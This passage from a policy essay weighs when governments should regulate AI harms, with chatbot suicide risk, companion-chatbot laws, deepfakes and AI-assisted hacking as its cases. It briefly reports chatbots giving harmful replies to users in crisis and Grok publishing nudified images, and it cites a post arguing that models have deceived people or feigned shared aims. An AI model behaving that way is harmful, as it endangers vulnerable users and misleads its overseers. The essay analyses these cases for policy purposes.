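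Trials provide stronger evidence. In a Dartmouth College trial, Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to use Therabot, a chatbot designed and trained for therapy, or to join a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among the users with depression, much more than among those on the waiting list. Staff watched the conversations and stepped in when somebody seemed to be in danger. The trial shows that a chatbot can help under these conditions, but it didn't test general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

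Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a larger trial of ChatGPT itself, randomly assigning 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks (Fang et al., 2025). People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without it.

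Chatbots also change faster than researchers can study them. Transluce, an AI research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with fiction and role-play about suicide. A lawsuit over a death in 2025 concerns a model that most people no longer use. Old cases are therefore a poor guide to the present risk, but the improvement also suggests that companies could have fixed some of the problems earlier.

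### What governments did while the evidence was thin

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. If the lawsuit was the first credible warning, New York took about a year to bring its first law on companion chatbots into force. The first American law prompted by private sexual images took two years and nine months.

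| Measure | Date | Mainly gathers evidence or restricts the product? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study | Ordered September 2025 | Gathers evidence |
| New York's first law | In force November 2025 | Restricts, but lightly |
| California's SB 243 | In force January 2026, with reports from July 2027 | Both |
| GUARD Act, a federal bill | Introduced October 2025 | Restricts |
| California's audit law | Signed September 2026 | Both |
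| New York's second law | In force 1 January 2027 | Restricts |

The FTC (2025) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test their chatbots, monitor harm to children and make money from keeping users engaged. It used a power meant for broad studies, not for enforcing the law against a particular company. The FTC appears not to have published any findings by early December 2026. In October it separately subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

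New York's first law requires companies to remind users that they are talking to a machine, and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal talk and referring people to crisis services. These duties cost little, and a legislature could easily repeal them. California's SB 243 has similar rules, with extra protection for children. It also requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their procedures and stating how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year.

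That number will be hard to interpret because it counts referrals, not people, and the law does not require companies to report how many users they have. As with abuse images, the most careful company could look the most dangerous. A company that shows its helpline message at the slightest hint of distress would report more referrals.

By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. They differ in which products they cover. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have lobbied for wording that exempts some of their main products. The scope of these laws matters because OpenAI's figures and most of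 the lawsuits concern ChatGPT, a general assistant that many people would not call a companion.

Later measures went further. California now requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. These include flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Justine Gluck of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. A ban on flattery, for example, could discourage developers from letting chatbots praise a child's homework.

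Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. A year later, the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

Companies introduced their own safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI launched parental controls that can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in danger. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the alerts had not worked as promised.

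### The data that only companies hold

Outside researchers can test models with invented users, as Transluce did, but they can't see what happens to real users. The companies could answer several of the open questions by releasing a few totals, without exposing anyone's conversations.

| What a company could publish | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The share of users flagged each month, using the same software on old and new conversations | Whether the problem is growing, and how fast |
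| The share of flagged conversations that clinicians confirm | How many of the 1.2 million are false positives |
| The number of different people flagged in a year | Whether the yearly total is nearer 1.2 million or 62 million |
| The share of flagged users who received a harmful reply | How many people the chatbot itself put at risk |
| What happened to users who received a new safeguard earlier than others | Whether the safeguard helps |

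OpenAI has published part of the fourth item. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide by 65%, but it did not publish the original rate. If one in 100 of the 1.2 million people had been receiving such a reply each week, the update cut that number from 12,000 to 4,200. If one in ten had been, the number fell from 120,000 to 42,000.

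The last item would come closest to showing cause and effect. Companies often release updates to some users before others. If they chose the first group at random, they would have the comparison group that social media researchers lacked, and could check whether people who received the safeguard were less likely to be talking about suicide a month later.

An effect on deaths would be harder to detect. At the world average rate, two groups of ten million users would each have about 900 suicides a year. A trial of that size would probably detect a safeguard that prevented one in seven of them, but chance variation would hide the effect of one that prevented one in fifty. Someone would also have to match accounts to death records, which raises serious privacy questions. The trial would also compare only two versions of a chatbot. To compare a chatbot with none, researchers would have to ask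 people to stop using it for several weeks, as they did with Facebook.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already shared anonymised information with Transluce about how real users seek support, which Transluce used to make its simulations more realistic. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was meant to review. If that account is right, confirming flagged conversations would take far more staff than OpenAI has given the task.

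## Rules for when to act, tested on the cases

In each of the six cases, at least one government has adopted a burdensome measure, meaning a criminal penalty or a limit on what a product may do. The table lists an early example from each case.

| Case and measure | What anyone had counted | Did the growth prove real? | Response lag | Reversible? | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private sexual images: California's law, 2013 | Victims' accounts and small surveys | Unknown, because later surveys asked different questions | 2 years 9 months | Repeal is simple, but past punishments remain | Unknown |
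| Sexual deepfakes: Virginia's law, 2019 | 7,964 videos on websites | Yes, though much of it was in still images that nobody counted | 1 year 8 months | As above | Unknown |
| AI-generated CSAM: Britain's ban on tools made for it, in force by October 2026 | 7,007 images and videos in 2024, which analysts had checked | Partly; most of the American count was false positives | Up to 3½ years (none for the images, which were already illegal) | As above | Unknown, and hard to enforce |
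| Election deepfakes: Texas's law, 2019 | Almost none | Use grew in 2026, but nobody has shown harm to an election | None; the law came first | As above | No study has found one |
| Social media: Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, 2025 | Use by almost every teenager | Use, yes; researchers dispute the harm | 8 years 4 months | Fairly easily | Accounts fell by a fifth; wellbeing did not measurably change |
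| Chatbots: New York's ban on "unsafe" features for minors, from January 2027 | One estimate from OpenAI, plus lawsuits | Unknown | 2 years 2 months | Easily, if developers can switch the features back on | Not yet in force |

The lag for social media runs from Jean Twenge's 2017 article, and the lag for chatbots from the first lawsuit over a teenager's death.

No government in the table had two comparable counts of victims when it acted, so none knew how fast the harm was growing. More research did not bring faster action. Researchers had studied social media far more than anything else in the table, yet it had the longest lag. The quickest responses relied on older laws. For example, American regulators took 18 days to rule against AI voices in automated calls.

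Three rules for deciding when a government should act have prominent defenders. The first, which can be called the evidence rule, is to wait for strong evidence before taking costly measures. The severity rule is to act once a harm is serious and could plausibly grow. The trigger rule is to gather evidence before acting and to decide in advance which finding will set off which measure.

### The evidence rule

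During the 2024 argument over a California AI safety bill, 17 researchers stated the evidence rule in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policy is "highly committal", the evidence of risk should "meet a high evidentiary standard". They did not define "highly committal", and the rule's effect depends heavily on which policies the term covers.

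Casado (2024) argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of earlier computer systems. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and he told Fortune (2024) that he "clearly" had a bias. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, proposes in *Rules for Robots* that regulators should have to prove that a problem is substantial and usually systemic, rather than rely on a few chosen examples.

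Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17, and Sayash Kapoor start from liberty. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a state should not restrict freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their May 2026 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lists three features that make a measure harder to justify:

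- it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened;
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

The evidence rule does best on election deepfakes. Casado used them as his example of a baseless fear in December 2024, and two years later nobody has shown that they changed an election result. If California had waited, it would have avoided passing two laws that a judge later struck down.

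On private sexual images, the answer depends on whose version a government follows. Under the think tank's standard, California would have had to wait at least until 2016 for a national survey, and the first two surveys then gave figures of 2% and 8%. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's list, there was no special reason to wait. None of their three features applies, because the harm had already happened, the law punished the person who posted the picture, and a legislature passed it in the usual way. The same reasoning covers laws against people who make sexual deepfakes.

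The list also helps in judging bans on nudification tools. Minnesota's ban holds companies liable for what their users do, so it needs a stronger justification than a law against the users. But X could not easily have claimed to be a bystander in January 2026, because its own chatbot was publishing the nudified pictures.

The evidence rule works worst for social media. A government that waited without collecting data while Facebook spread from college to college permanently lost the chance to compare colleges that had it with colleges that did not yet. Researchers still disagree about the harm, so a strict reading of the rule would justify waiting indefinitely.

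In July 2025, the evidence on AI-generated CSAM looked stronger than in any of the other cases, but most of the 485,000 reports were false positives from Amazon. A high standard of evidence would have protected a government from being misled only if it required checking what the reports contained.

Defenders of the rule do recommend some action. In their 2024 article, Bommasani and colleagues also call for an early-warning system and for reports of harm after a model's release. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on how people misuse AI, and they support legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers. They reserve the higher standard for measures that restrict people.

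Critics reply that requests for more research can go on forever. The 2024 article proposes four milestones, including a classification of AI's risks and research on the marginal risk of each. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call these milestones unworkably vague and argue that existing work already reasonably meets them. For example, an earlier database had classified AI risks, and they find it unclear what would meet the first milestone if that does not.

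### The severity rule

Casper and colleagues also argue from history. In the 1950s, researchers found strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, describes how the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first federal regulation came in 1966 and required a one-line warning on each packet.

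Oil companies followed a similar course. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, their trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger.

Casper and colleagues present a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco alongside a 2024 letter from members of Congress about the California AI bill, and ask readers to guess which is which. Both the doctor and the members of Congress object to acting on the evidence then available. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 article had ties to companies that regulation might affect, which the article did not disclose.

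Their proposal is milder than this history might suggest. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 suggestions include registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents and monitoring how people use a model after release.

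*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, by the law professor Tokson (2024), defends a much stronger version. It recommends a "maximin" strategy for technologies that might cause a catastrophe, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson had human extinction in mind, and the method works poorly for smaller harms because it ignores how likely each outcome is. If a measure costs $10 million and a year's delay could add $40 million of damage, the worst result of acting is a loss of $10 million and the worst result of waiting is a loss of $50 million. Maximin therefore favours acting whether the chance of growth is 50% or one in a thousand. A government that followed it for every warning would soon be paying for many false alarms.

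The severity rule works well when a single case does great damage and the measure targets offenders. It would have supported California's 2013 law, Virginia's 2019 deepfake law and the ban on AI-generated CSAM, even without a count of victims.

The rule works less well for election deepfakes. A stolen election would be very serious, and growth in deepfakes was plausible in 2019 and again in 2024. Legislators who reasoned this way passed bans that courts struck down or that covered too short a period.

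The severity of a harm is no evidence that a measure against it will work. If a government had responded to Twenge's 2017 article by barring children from social media the next year, with age checks like Australia's, most of them would probably have kept using it. The American law against sex-trafficking websites addressed a terrible crime but produced hardly any prosecutions.

For chatbots, the severity rule supports acting now, because suicide is irreversible. But a ban on certain features could also take help away from lonely or depressed users, who may outnumber those the features harm. Requiring chatbots to detect suicidal talk and offer a helpline is less likely to do so than banning anything that might encourage attachment.

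The tobacco comparison fits best where a company holds the evidence, as Meta did with its research on teenage girls and as OpenAI does with its users' conversations. It fits private sexual images badly, because no industry was hiding proof and the main obstacles were disputes over free speech and badly drafted laws. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, which shares much of Casper and colleagues' view, concedes that AI also differs from tobacco in that some company leaders publicise the dangers of their own products, though perhaps for selfish reasons. Tobacco and oil are also famous cases because the warnings proved right, so they can't show how often a demand for more proof was reasonable.

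Kapoor and Narayanan worry about where early restrictions lead. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The government also limited exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations dropped those limits, and encryption now protects online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who wants early restrictions on AI to name one they would refuse to support.

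Tokson replies that their principle about controversial beliefs would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments already act on climate change and pandemics using estimates that can't be made exact. Casper and colleagues answer the slippery slope objection, at least for reporting duties. They argue that if the reports lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

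### The trigger rule

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes that developers or regulators commit in advance to specified protections for any model that gains a specified dangerous ability. The developer would delay release or further development until those protections are in place. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The model would have to refuse such requests reliably, and its developer would have to store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposes six abilities that could serve as triggers.

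This approach is attractive because people who disagree about the future can sign the same commitment. Someone who thinks the ability is a year away expects protections soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay only for tests. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

He also warns that such commitments suit a small number of separate catastrophes better than risks that "build up over many relatively smaller incidents". All six cases are of the second kind, so a trigger for them would have to depend on a count of harm, not on a test of what a model can do. The 2024 article that defends the evidence rule similarly suggests a "blueprint" that would match conditions such as demonstrated harms to policy responses.

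To see how such triggers might have worked, suppose that governments had set one for each case. All six in this table are invented.

| Trigger | When it would have gone off | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of adults say somebody shared a sexual image of them in the past year | Never, because no survey asked every year | 34 American states passed laws without it |
| 100,000 deepfake videos on websites | Not by 2023, when there were about 95,000 | Abuse had spread to still images of ordinary women |
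| 100,000 AI-linked CyberTipline reports in a year | First half of 2025 | Amazon was reporting false positives |
| $1 million of AI-generated political ads in one campaign | By late May 2026 | Campaigns were adopting AI, five months before the vote |
| Teenage depression 50% above its 2010 level | About 2015, if the rise was steady | Researchers could not agree on the cause |
| A rise of a quarter in the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning | Nobody outside OpenAI can tell | OpenAI has published the share once |

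Only the advertising trigger would have worked reasonably well. It measured spending rather than deception, but it would have left time to bring in a labelling law that legislators had already drafted. The count of deepfake videos would have reassured a government while the harm spread, and the CyberTipline count would have alarmed it for the wrong reason. The depression trigger would have gone off regardless of what was making teenagers unhappy, so it could justify an inquiry but hardly a ban on a particular product.

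In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten real incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents warranted a full response, two an alert and three no action. The criteria worked well for single, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but less well for Grok's deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots.

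Each Grok image was too minor to count on its own. The episode counted under Gomez and colleagues' criteria because assessors may group cases with a common cause. Even then, neither the deepfakes nor the chatbot harm reached the required severity level, the fourth of five, in any single category. The result therefore seems to have depended a good deal on the assessors' judgement.

Most existing laws don't allow such grouping. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A harm that kills one person at a time in separate conversations would never meet that threshold, however many people died. The European Union has better rules for banks, which must combine computer failures that share a cause and report them when, for example, they affect more than 100,000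 clients.

Gomez and colleagues recommend a different trigger for ongoing harms. Banks always lose some money to fraud, so they monitor losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a defined tolerance. A regulator could likewise watch for an abnormal change in how often users show signs of crisis, instead of waiting for one terrible event. Setting a baseline would require an agreed definition of those signs. For example, Gomez and colleagues describe OpenAI's 0.07% figure as including suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI counted those separately and found them to be about twice as common.

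Definitions matter just as much for Grok. Gomez and colleagues put the peak at about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated an average of 190 sexualised images a minute over 11 days, or 11,400 an hour. Grok would have crossed a threshold of 10,000 images an hour under the Center's definition but not under Gomez and colleagues'.

A reporting system can also collect too much. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends making reports compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for everything else. It warns that vague duties can fill a system with poor reports, much as Amazon and TikTok did to the CyberTipline. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues adds that governments should be ready to replace a metric that stops being useful, not just adjust its threshold. In 2020, replacing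 the count of deepfake videos would have been more useful than any change to its threshold.

Supporters of gathering evidence first sometimes overlook the people left unprotected during the wait. If California had spent 2013 to 2016 running surveys, women whose former partners posted their pictures would have had no remedy in the meantime, and no plausible result would have made the law unnecessary. Evidence should come first only when it could change the decision. It could have changed decisions about social media, where a survey of children in 2010 would be very useful now.

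A trigger also needs someone to enforce it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a list of triggers written in 2020 would have included AI that deceives people or pretends to share their aims. It argues that companies should pause because models have now done this or come close. Even if a pause is the wrong response, companies are not bound by a trigger that was never written down. Karnofsky thinks voluntary commitments will not be enough in the long run, and expects regulation and independent auditors to take over. He describes the early versions as prototypes that may look ill-conceived within a year or two.

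### The break-ins of autumn 2026

In early December 2026, governments have to decide how to respond to a sharp rise in computer break-ins. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026). On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, December 2026).

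The Japanese figure is equivalent to 52 reports a day, or about 1,560 in a 30-day month. That is nearly eight times the spring level, which implies a doubling time of about two months if the growth was steady. Chance can't explain the difference, because at the spring rate 16 days would have brought at most about 107 reports, give or take ten.

Reports did rise, but separate attacks may have risen much less, because a break-in at one software supplier can oblige hundreds of its customers to report. If 600 of the 830 reports came about this way, the other 230 would be a rate of about 430 a month, a little over twice the spring level, and the doubling time would be more than five months. Victims often discover a break-in weeks after it happens, so a burst of reports in October may reflect attacks spread over the summer. It may also reflect better detection tools.

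The count is even less informative about AI's role. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but an organisation whose customer records are stolen usually can't see what software the thief used. The British agency says attackers have been pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. A model on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with any AI company. Somebody who ticked an "AI involved" box on a breach report would often be guessing, and the box could go wrong as NCMEC's did.

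The two agencies' statements are some evidence, because their staff investigate attacks directly. But "a marked rise" gives no figure, and a warning about who is being targeted doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. The British agency also said that the attacks were not new in kind, only faster, cheaper and more persistent. Those changes still matter for the ceiling, because the attacker's own labour used to limit how many organisations one person could attack.

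A government that followed the evidence rule would spend money on defence and not restrict AI models. Months before the break-ins, Kapoor and Narayanan's essay warned that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies were poorly protected. They recommend using AI to test such systems for weaknesses and paying experts who report flaws. They think limits on models would achieve little because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The British agency found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which supports their recommendations. Better defence also works whether or not the attacker used AI, so the government can start without knowing how much AI contributes to attacks.

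The drawback is that this approach is slow. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is bad at the funding and coordination it would take. They point to the early internet, when better software and faster repairs eventually brought new kinds of attack under control. The California report draws a gloomier lesson from the same history. In 1988 a student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of all machines on the internet within a day, using the kinds of weakness researchers had described years earlier. Many of the security gaps remained when the network became commercial. Both accounts are fair, since defences improved, but only after attackers had done a great deal of damage.

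Under the severity rule, the possibility of attacks on hospitals and power supplies would justify stronger action. The most drastic option would be to stop developers from publishing the weights of models that are good at hacking, and the best argument for it is that nobody can recall a model after release. But the attackers already have the models they are using, so a ban adopted now would affect only later models, and its benefit would depend on how much more dangerous those turned out to be. It would also affect defenders, who use open models too. Requiring AI companies to check who their customers are and report hacking attempts would be quicker and easier to undo, and would at least reach the people buying resold access.

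SB 53's thresholds would miss most of these break-ins, because few of them would do $1 billion of damage alone. A tolerance like the ones banks use for fraud would have caught the rise early. If Japan had set it at 400 reports a month, twice the spring level, reports would have passed it on October 8. But a count of breaches should trigger only measures against breaches, such as emergency help for victims and deadlines for fixing known flaws. A limit on AI models needs a second trigger based on AI's role in the attacks.

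Japan's regulator could estimate fairly cheaply what share of the 830 cases involved AI. Examining 100 of them, chosen at random, would give the share to within about ten percentage points, provided that investigators could classify most of them. Investigators should record "cannot tell" separately, and should group reports that trace back to the same supplier and count each group as one attack. The evidence is already strong enough to justify paying for better defences immediately, but until somebody does this study, it is too weak to show that new limits on models would have stopped many of the break-ins.
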